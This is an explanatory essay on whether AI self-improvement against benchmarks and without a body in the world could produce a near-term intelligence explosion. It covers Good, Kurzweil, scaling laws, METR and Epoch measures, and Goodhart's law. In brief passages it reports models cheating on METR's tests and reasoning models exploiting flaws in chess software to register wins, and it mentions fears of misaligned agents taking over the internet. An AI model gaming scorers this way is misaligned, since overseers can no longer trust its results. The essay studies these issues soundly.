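# Goodhart and embodiment arguments against a near-term intelligence explosion

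## What is the intelligence explosion hypothesis, and what do these critics dispute?

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the claim that AI able to improve AI will set off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine ability that soon takes it well past human ability. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was speculation about machines nobody knew how to build. In 2026 the head of a leading AI company wrote that the process was starting across his industry.

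Many of the standard doubts about an intelligence explosion are economic: good ideas run out, chips are scarce, and experiments take time. Another group of critics focuses on what intelligence is and where a system gets it. They argue that faster computers do not make proportionally more intelligent machines, that a system improving itself against its own tests mostly gets better at those tests, and that intelligence needs a body, or at least a world to act in.

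### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He was not writing a warning. Good opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The rest follows in a few steps:

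1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine is better at designing machines than any person, and can design one better than itself.
3. The new machine is better at every intellectual activity, design included, so it can design a better one again.
4. The process repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make". As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, step 3 is only implicit in Good's text. However, the word "explosion" depends on it.

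Good's argument leaves gaps. A machine could be better than every living engineer at designing machines and still fail to design a better one, if the next improvement is harder than the last by more than the machine's extra skill can cover. Or it could succeed each time by a smaller margin, so that improvement would eventually stall. Most of the later literature addresses these gaps.

Good's version also defines the machine as better than humans at everything before the loop begins. The current version starts from something much narrower, the automation of AI R&D, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that this work may well be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched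 data on how they do it themselves. (The paper's more than twenty co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.) This starting point is more modest than Good's, and so more plausible. But the loop now has to produce the general ability that Good assumed at the start, and the objections about tests and bodies are aimed at that step.

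### Weak and strong, software and hardware

People who argue about the intelligence explosion are often arguing about different claims. The weak version says that AI that contributes to AI research will bring on a period of rapid progress, which may then level off. The strong version adds that progress will feed on itself, so the rate of improvement will keep rising for a long time. Defenders who distinguish the two argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A burst that later faded would meet that definition, so a critic who refutes only endless acceleration has not ruled out an intelligence explosion in this sense.

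Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sorts the possibilities more finely. A self-improvement loop might fizzle out. It might multiply the speed of progress by some fixed amount and stop there. Or it might produce growth faster than any exponential, and here he separates two cases that earlier models had run together. In one, the curve rises towards a vertical line, so that the model reaches infinity at a definite date. In the other it climbs ever more steeply and never reaches such a date. The difference turns on what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on: endlessly many generations then fit into two years. Put a floor of three months under each generation and only four fit into the same two years, however large the gain from each. (Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects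 a real infinity. The vertical line marks a point before which something outside the model must take over.)

The generation time matters to the critics, though Ord does not write as one. If every round of improvement has to include months of contact with patients, customers or machinery, then each round will take at least that long, however capable the AI in the data centre is.

The other distinction concerns what the AI improves. Sceptics used to argue that even if an AI designed better chips, someone would still have to build the factories. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought tries to avoid this objection by asking what would happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed and only the software improved. Software here means the structure of the models, the training methods, the data, and the surrounding code that lets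 a model use tools. An explosion driven by these improvements alone is called a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also concentrate on this kind, largely because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

The software route doesn't require new factories, but the Goodhart and embodiment objections apply to it most strongly because it could run almost entirely inside a data centre. An explosion that relied on chip plants and robots would have plenty of contact with the physical world, which would also make it slower.

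### What "near-term" means in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger.

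Three months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and said "We are not there yet". The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because Amodei's "starting to happen" makes sense only in Ord's wide sense of the term, which covers everything from a little AI help with research to a loop with no people in it. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing legal speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning the loop with no people in it. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the offer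 so small that it nearly left him speechless.

Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor without human involvement, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI would complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and they think full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously. They write that productivity gains so far have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Given these forecasts, "near-term" here means roughly the rest of this decade.

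The evidence behind these dates includes Anthropic's own figures on how much of its work AI does. The company reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that in August 2026 AI did 26% of its research and development work while people supervised only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. These figures don't measure how much faster the work goes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made an outside estimate of speed. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years on certain tasks, and METR's researchers think AI's growing share of the research work could account for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

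If that estimate is even roughly right, the feedback loop exists and already has some effect, so it would be wrong to deny that AI speeds up AI research at all. The Goodhart and embodiment objections don't depend on denying this. Their proponents would emphasize that the estimate applies to "certain tasks."

### Tests, targets and Goodhart's law

Nobody can measure intelligence directly, so AI developers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems with an automatic check on each answer. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one developers care about, in this case programming skill.

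Developers also use scores of this sort to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call a set of such tasks, with its automatic scoring, a reinforcement learning environment. Deployment is the use of the system by real users or in real operations, outside the developer's tests. In deployment, the results come from customers, courts, machines and patients, not from a scoring rule that an engineer wrote in advance.

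The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, if a university starts promoting researchers by the number of papers they publish, some researchers will split one paper into three. The count, which had been a fair sign of who was productive, then rises without any increase in research.

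Proxies can still be useful under Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how optimising a metric can improve a system until further optimisation becomes ineffective or harmful. That point may come only after a lot of useful improvement. Whether the law prevents an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how much AI systems can improve by optimising proxies before higher scores stop reflecting greater ability, which the law alone does not determine.

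### The three objections

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often rely on the decades-long exponential growth in computing power. The philosopher David Thorstad, among others, replies that intelligence need not grow as quickly. If each equal gain in ability takes, say, ten times as much computation as the last, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in ability.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the objection from Goodhart's law. Tom Reed argues in this essay that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because its gains would not carry over to anything outside the laboratory. He credits earlier versions of the view to Herbie Bradley and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

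The embodiment thesis is the claim that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, holds a version of it. The AI researcher François Chollet holds a related but looser view, that intelligence is tied to an environment and a culture as well as to a brain. On either view, a mind isolated from the world has little means of becoming more intelligent.

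Few of these critics think superhuman AI is impossible. They dispute how fast it will come and by what route. Reed says that superintelligence is possible and that the world almost certainly will not look normal in fifty years. He expects superintelligence to arrive through deployment, as companies put models to work in one industry after another and collect what they learn there. Heylighen expects it to come from a network of people and machines that grows more capable as a whole. Neither believes that a sealed data centre will automate AI research and, a year later, produce a system that can cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company (both Reed's examples).

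The defenders concede some of this. Chan and colleagues allow that progress in fields such as biology might have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier feedback from the real world, and that AI could become superhuman at cyber operations and mathematics long before it does so generally. The remaining disagreement is mostly about transfer, which is when training on some tasks makes a system better at tasks it was not trained on. If a system that becomes superb at AI research also becomes good at most other things, or learns to pick them up very quickly, then Good's conclusion still holds despite the narrower start. If not, the system will excel at AI research but still have to learn fields such as medicine and management by working in them.

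The disagreement matters for policy. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to see what happens inside AI companies, because the relevant systems are used there first and much of the automation could be hidden from outsiders. Reed thinks the growing focus on internal use of AI "may well be misplaced". He argues that whoever holds records of real economic activity has much of the bargaining power, and suggests that these data holders, including European industry, have not yet noticed.

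## Does exponentially growing computing power mean exponentially growing intelligence?

Thorstad replies that intelligence need not grow as fast as computing power. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had made famous the inference from exponential growth in computing power to exponential growth in intelligence. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so growth was exponential and its rate was rising. The trend had already continued through several changes of technology, from electromechanical calculators to vacuum tubes and single transistors, so Kurzweil expected it to continue after the end of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip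 about every two years.

He then estimated that a brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, based on a hundred billion neurons with a thousand connections each and 200 calculations per second in every connection. On his trend, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, and enough to match ten billion brains around 2049. He expected machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century.

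That last forecast is about intelligence, but Kurzweil's charts show only calculations per second, not how much intelligence a calculation produces. His mathematical model also has no variable for intelligence. In the model, computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so both grow exponentially.

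Kurzweil called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for intelligence, and expected the rest to come from scanning the brain and copying its design. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years and hardware every year. At those rates, hardware would improve by a factor of nearly 17 million over 24 years, and software productivity by a factor of 16. But he thought a computer that reached human-level intelligence would inevitably go far beyond it, because machines can copy a learned skill in seconds and run millions of times faster than neurons.

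### Faster thinking and better thinking

The AI theorist Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that running faster is not the same as being more intelligent. He distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is only a rapid increase in computing resources. The argument for a singularity that he finds most compelling supports only a speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

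Hutter asks what has exploded at the end of those four years. If an AI lives in a simulated world and both speed up together, it behaves the same way, only faster. If only the AI speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it also gets fewer observations per hour of thought, and there may be a limit to what thinking can extract from limited information. Hutter adds that if two programs give identical answers to every question, the quicker one isn't obviously more intelligent.

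Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

The dog example is a good argument against the idea that speed alone is enough, but it is weaker against the way developers actually use computing power. They use much of it to train larger networks on more data, which produces a different system that can do different things. Walsh himself credits the advances of his day in speech recognition and vision largely to bigger networks and data sets, which needed more processing power. Hutter also accepts that many algorithms make better decisions with more computation, although their performance tends to level off in realistic learning problems.

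Speed alone could also bring about an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as years of advances in months or less. A team of researchers of ordinary ability, working a hundred times faster, would get through ten years of thinking in about five weeks. If their work involved no waiting for experiments, that would meet the definition without anyone on the team becoming cleverer.

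### Diminishing returns and the complexity brake

Walsh's more damaging argument is that each improvement may be smaller than the last. Walsh says most AI systems so far have shown diminishing returns, with easy gains at the start and great difficulty afterwards, whereas people who expect a singularity usually assume that each generation of AI improves on the last by a roughly constant fraction. If the first redesign adds half of the original intelligence, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, the system can improve itself forever without getting beyond double its starting level.

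The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches the same limit with a different argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He assumes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could design one only 19% more intelligent again, and the gains would keep shrinking, so the total approaches a doubling of the first AI's intelligence.

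Naam's numbers follow if every machine starts from scratch and has the same time to work. But each machine might instead continue its predecessor's work, with a given level requiring a *total* amount of thought proportional to the square of that level. Ability would then rise linearly without limit, because thinking speed would increase in proportion to the difficulty of the next step. If the total thought required rises only in proportion to the level, growth is exponential. If it rises more slowly than that, growth is faster than exponential. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the problem gets harder, which can't be determined from chip speeds.

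Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that understanding a natural system gets harder very quickly as scientists go deeper into it, because they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs the case. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen considered each of these unlikely by 2045, because the first two need knowledge of the brain that is not growing exponentially, and the complexity brake also applies to AI research.

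AI Impacts objects that such qualitative claims can't settle a date, because AI might still arrive by 2045 even if progress is slow and the distance long. Since then, building AI from scratch has gone much further than Allen's argument suggested it would, mostly without a theory of cognition. The brake slows understanding, but developers found they could make networks more capable by training them on more data while understanding little of how they work. The brake could still slow progress later if further advances require the kind of understanding developers have so far done without.

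Walsh's 2016 argument about "meta-intelligence" has also become weaker. He wrote that getting better at a task differs from getting better at learning, and pointed out that improved speech recognition had not improved deep learning itself. That was a fair observation at the time, but today's systems, unlike speech recognisers, write much of the code used in AI research, so one of the tasks they are getting better at is improving AI.

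### What ten times the computing buys

Researchers have measured these returns in a few fields. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records on five of them. For each field, they estimated how much performance improves when computing power rises tenfold, and how much of the variation in performance is explained by variation in computing power.

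| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation accounted for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error | 0.33°F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the true structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success rate | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

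(Elo is the rating system of competitive chess. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them.)

In all five fields, computing power had to multiply for performance to rise by a fixed amount. It grew by 38% a year in chess and 95% a year in Go. Thompson and colleagues warn that if hardware stops getting cheaper, the cost of each further gain will multiply too, and progress in many fields will slow.

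The evidence is weaker for some of the five rows than for others. The protein result rests on five systems, because only five of the roughly 200 papers the team reviewed gave usable figures on computing. The oil result covers one company, after the team dropped three others for thin or implausible data, and it holds only after correcting for the fact that companies drill the easy wells first. Another problem, common to all five rows, is that computing and program design improved together. Thompson and colleagues say that their estimates for computing implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to exploit it. They also cite a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, several years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him. To show that computing causes the gains, they cite engineers' experiments, such as weather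 forecasters letting a calculation run twice as long to see whether the forecast improves. Those tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they don't show that it accounts for 94% of the improvement.

Economists usually assume a power law, under which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by some smaller factor. Thompson and colleagues' central claim is that multiplying the input only adds a fixed amount to the output. If computing power grows exponentially, a power law still makes performance grow exponentially, though more slowly, while the additive rule makes it grow linearly.

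But the data barely distinguish the additive rule from a power law. The team also fitted power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. These account for 80% of the variation in chess, against 88% for the additive rule, and 63% in Go, against 49%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one set is for ratings and the other for their logarithms. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies a rating by 1.12, and a curve that shallow looks much like a straight line over the range of ratings that programs have had.

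A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses computer chess to question Good's argument. Chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Designing machines may be similar, with a machine's design skill growing only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If intelligence then rises at a rate proportional to that logarithm, after time T it will have grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. The post presents this as plausible, not proven. That is enough to dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it doesn't settle whether one will happen.

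### A scaling law by hand

For language models, the usual measure of what computing buys is loss, the size of the model's error when it predicts the next word of a text it hasn't seen. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the computing power, data or model size used in training. Take an illustrative one in which loss falls as computing power to the power 0.05:

L = k × C^(−0.05)

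In the equation L = kC^(−0.05), L is the loss, C is the computing power and k is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss requires 2^20 times as much computing power, or about a million times. If developers use five times as much computing power each year, that takes 8.6 years.

Better chips could supply only a small part of the millionfold increase in computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls by a factor of about 20 over those 8.6 years, and spending has to rise some 53,000-fold to supply the rest. A training run that costs $1 billion at the start would cost $53 trillion at the end, so on these assumptions nobody could afford to produce an intelligence explosion by buying more chips.

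However, the formula relates computing to loss, and loss is not intelligence. With exponentially growing computing, the loss itself falls exponentially, by nearly 8% a year. And a halving of the loss can look small or enormous, depending on what one counts. By the usual convention, loss is the natural logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If it falls from 2 to 1, the model's typical probability for the correct word rises from about 14% to 37%. Its typical probability for a whole ten-word passage rises 22,000-fold. The same improvement is a halving, a near tripling or a 22,000-fold gain. (Text is also partly unpredictable, so a real loss can't keep halving forever.)

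### The trouble with units

Every claim about the shape of intelligence growth, including the critics' claims, depends on how intelligence is measured. Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, but he assumes that some reasonable scale exists. Hutter illustrates the problem with an imaginary chess program. Perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1, and the program has intelligence t at time t, so it improves steadily and reaches perfection at time 1 without an explosion. If intelligence is instead measured as 1/(1 − t), every program keeps its rank, but the score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, though he admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous.

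The same change of scale works on the real chess data. Elo is already a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. An extra 242 points therefore multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by four. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, which is linear growth in Elo but exponential growth of about 24% a year in the odds. The Princeton post calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, and it may well be, but the trend looks linear partly because of that choice.

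The research organisation Epoch AI combines about three dozen benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability exceeds difficulty. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. It finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have gained only 6 points a year.

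METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the logarithm of the human time and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about a seventeenfold increase each year.

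One measure shows a straight line and the other a steep exponential. In Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gain of 24 points. Between the same two models, METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes, about sixtyfold. The two measures are compatible, because when Epoch AI compared them, it took the logarithm of the time horizon, and the exponential became roughly straight.

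Neither scale can settle the dispute. Epoch's index has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale. If the statistical model is right, a gain of ten points means the same anywhere on the index, but 150 is not 15% more capability than 130, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, so it has no meaning on this index. Critics therefore can't use the straight line as evidence that intelligence fails to grow exponentially. They can still use the index to check whether progress is getting faster, and since September 2024 it has been fast but steady.

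Minutes have a real zero, so an AI with a four-hour horizon handles tasks four times as long as one with a one-hour horizon, but it isn't necessarily four times as intelligent. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets 99% of steps right will complete half of all 69-step tasks. Raising its reliability by half a percentage point, to 99.5%, doubles that length to 138 steps. The doubling may be what matters to an employer, since a nearly finished task can be worthless, but it describes performance on a certain kind of task. Long horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR described its readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and some readings are harder to interpret because models cheat on the tests.

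### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. An exponential curve has to plot a single quantity, and they deny that intelligence can be measured as one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system can be excellent with some and hopeless with others. Reducing this to one number requires listing the kinds of task and deciding how much each should count. For any such formula, they argue, another one about as plausible would give a very different result.

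They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and prone to surprising errors even where it excels. They point out that an IQ score may correlate with broader abilities in humans but not in machines. The same caution applies to Epoch's index, which can summarise many benchmarks in a single number because AI models that do well on one tend to do well on others. This pattern holds for recent models and tests, but it could change if developers concentrated on a few skills.

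Hutter describes a way around this difficulty from the philosopher David Chalmers, which is to leave intelligence undefined and argue that particular capacities associated with it might explode. This makes the hypothesis less general. An explosion in programming and mathematics would be smaller than an explosion in every capacity, and how much smaller would depend on how well those skills transfer to other areas. It might still be dangerous, since skill at programming carries over to breaking into computer systems.

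### How much of the hypothesis survives

Kurzweil is wrong to infer exponential growth in intelligence from exponential growth in computing power alone. Intelligence may not be the sort of thing that can grow exponentially. Anyone who forecasts an intelligence explosion needs a separate argument about what the added computing power will achieve.

It also doesn't follow that progress will be slow or harmless. Chess programs' ratings rose linearly, with no change in pace as they passed the human level, and by 2021 the best program stood 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. Epoch AI, which documents the exponential rise in inputs, expects larger investments to keep producing large advances, and judged that the likely bottlenecks on growth up to 2030 could be overcome.

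A forecast can also avoid the question of units by comparing how long the same progress takes at two different speeds, as Chan and colleagues' definition does. Changing the scale, for example to a logarithmic one, does not affect the answer. If Epoch's index rose 42 points in three months, that would be three years of progress at the recent rate. The same burst would appear on METR's measure as about twelve doublings in three months, and both measures would show an explosion.

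New chips and power stations take too long to build to drive a near-term intelligence explosion, so most of it would have to come from software. Hutter thought even this implausible with fixed computing power, although he gave little argument for his view. A software-driven explosion would also depend heavily on the scores the systems use to identify which of their changes are improvements.

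## Would an AI that improves itself against tests gain real ability?

Reed thinks it would gain little outside programming. In condensed form, Reed's argument has five steps:

1. Getting good at most things takes practice.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't solve this, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist at all.
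4. Simulation doesn't solve it either. Automated researchers can't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and some data arises only when people in a market act on preferences that no simulator knows.
5. So outside programming, the data for superintelligence will come only from deploying AI throughout the economy.

The Goodhart objection rests on two of these claims, that skill takes practice and that an isolated AI can't tell whether it is improving.

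### Practice, skill and intelligence

Reed points to how uneven current AI is in practice. Models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe, which would be odd if they were accumulating a single general ability. He also cites how developers add new skills. Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments, says each one takes one engineer a week and targets one observed failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if such training generalised well, AI companies would have shown it by now, though he acknowledges that he may be misjudging it.

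The week it takes to build each environment is weaker evidence than it looks, because building environments is software work and automated researchers could build thousands at a time. But they would need to know whether each environment rewards the right behaviour, which raises the problem of judging success again.

François Chollet gave a theoretical reason to separate practised skill from intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. If two systems play a game equally well, the one that needed fifty games of practice is far more intelligent by this definition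 than the one that needed fifty million.

By Chollet's definition, a higher score after practice on similar tasks isn't a gain in intelligence, which supports Reed. But the definition also gives automated researchers a target, because an AI that learned very efficiently would need little practice at anything. Reed replies that these researchers couldn't tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. The researchers would at least have programming, mathematics and games, and they could hold back whole subjects to test how fast each algorithm learned them. It is hard to know from inside a data centre whether the better algorithm would also learn medicine or management quickly. Reed gives the example of becoming president, where a future Claude 8 would have to use a test of this skill to decide whether its new algorithm had made Claude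 9 better at it.

### Four ways a score can mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. A company might make many versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest on a programming test.

In the regressional variant, the score is the true goal plus some noise, so a version with a very high score was probably lucky as well as good. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about AI agents, describes this variant as the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. Its example of the variant is a basketball team that picks its players by height alone.

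In the extremal variant, selection reaches cases where the score is no longer correlated with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant cite wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their designers allowed for. Among ordinary answers to a question, longer ones may usually be better, and an automatic scorer that has learned this may keep favouring length when answers become absurdly long. The problem doesn't appear in ordinary answers, so it is harder to foresee than noise.

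The causal variant arises when someone raises the score without advancing the goal. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills will raise marks on two different tests, but a mark on either one is then less informative about the student. In the adversarial variant, someone with other aims exploits the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. In AI development, the model itself could exploit the measure.

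### What picking the top scorer buys

To illustrate the regressional variant, suppose that a candidate's score is its true ability plus an independent error, and that both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the top score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

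Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of that is real. When both means are zero:

expected ability = score × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(error))

Here the two variances are equal, so half of the score is real and the winner's expected ability is about 2.3.

The score exaggerates the gain by a factor of two, but the gain is still large. A candidate with an ability of 2.3 is better than about 99% of the candidates. A perfect test would have picked one with an ability of 3.24, so the noisy test achieves 71% of the possible gain. Even if the errors have three times the spread of true ability, the winner's expected ability is 1.0, better than about 85% of the candidates.

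Testing more candidates also helps, though slowly. The top scorer among a million would have an expected ability of about 3.4. The company could do better by repeating the process, using each winner as the starting point for 1,000 new variants. If ability varied as much in every batch as in the first, real ability would rise by 2.3 each round. In this mildest form, Goodhart's law slows self-improvement but doesn't stop it.

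### When extreme errors are common

The result depends on the errors following a normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. If they instead follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with far more extreme values, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates typically scores around 460, but its expected true ability is less than 0.01. It wins because it has the largest error. The highest-scoring of ten candidates would have greater expected ability.

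Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the errors are independent of ability. If they are sufficiently heavier-tailed than ability, then as the required score rises, the expected ability of the candidates who reach it approaches the average of all candidates. If the errors are light-tailed and ability has no upper bound, that expected ability rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

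In AI development, a bug could cause an extreme error. For example, if a flaw in a speed test let a program stop the clock, the program might score a millionfold speed-up, more than any real improvement could achieve.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores given by two openly available reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people will prefer. They scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts and searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

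Even if a test's errors have light tails, selecting for high scores may not improve ability, because the errors may depend on ability. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is right on average at every level of ability. Candidates within one standard deviation of the mean get scores with noise of standard deviation 2, and everyone else gets an exact score. The very highest scores then go to candidates of middling ability who got lucky, so extreme selection produces no gain.

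### Using the same test again

In the one-round example, errors are luck that vanishes when the candidate takes another test. But a version of a model may also happen to suit the quirks of a particular test, and its successors can inherit that advantage.

Suppose each generation consists of 1,000 variants of the last winner, which differ from it in ability and in their knack for the test. At first, the differences in each have a standard deviation of 1. Real improvements then get harder to find, so the spread in ability halves with each generation, while the knack stays as easy to improve as before.

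| Generation | Rise in score | Rise in ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

After three generations the score has risen by 11.5 and ability by 3.2. Someone who watched only the score would think the AI was still improving fast, when its ability had almost stopped rising. This is close to what Reed means by a Goodhart singularity.

A new test in each generation would expose the problem, because a knack for the old test wouldn't help on the new one. The company could also average 16 independent fresh tests to cut the error to a quarter of a single test's, which would nearly triple the real gain in the third generation, to about 0.6. The gains would still shrink, because fresh tests don't make real improvements easier to find.

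### When the AI can influence the scorer

So far the candidates have had no way to affect how the scorer works, but a capable AI may find one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

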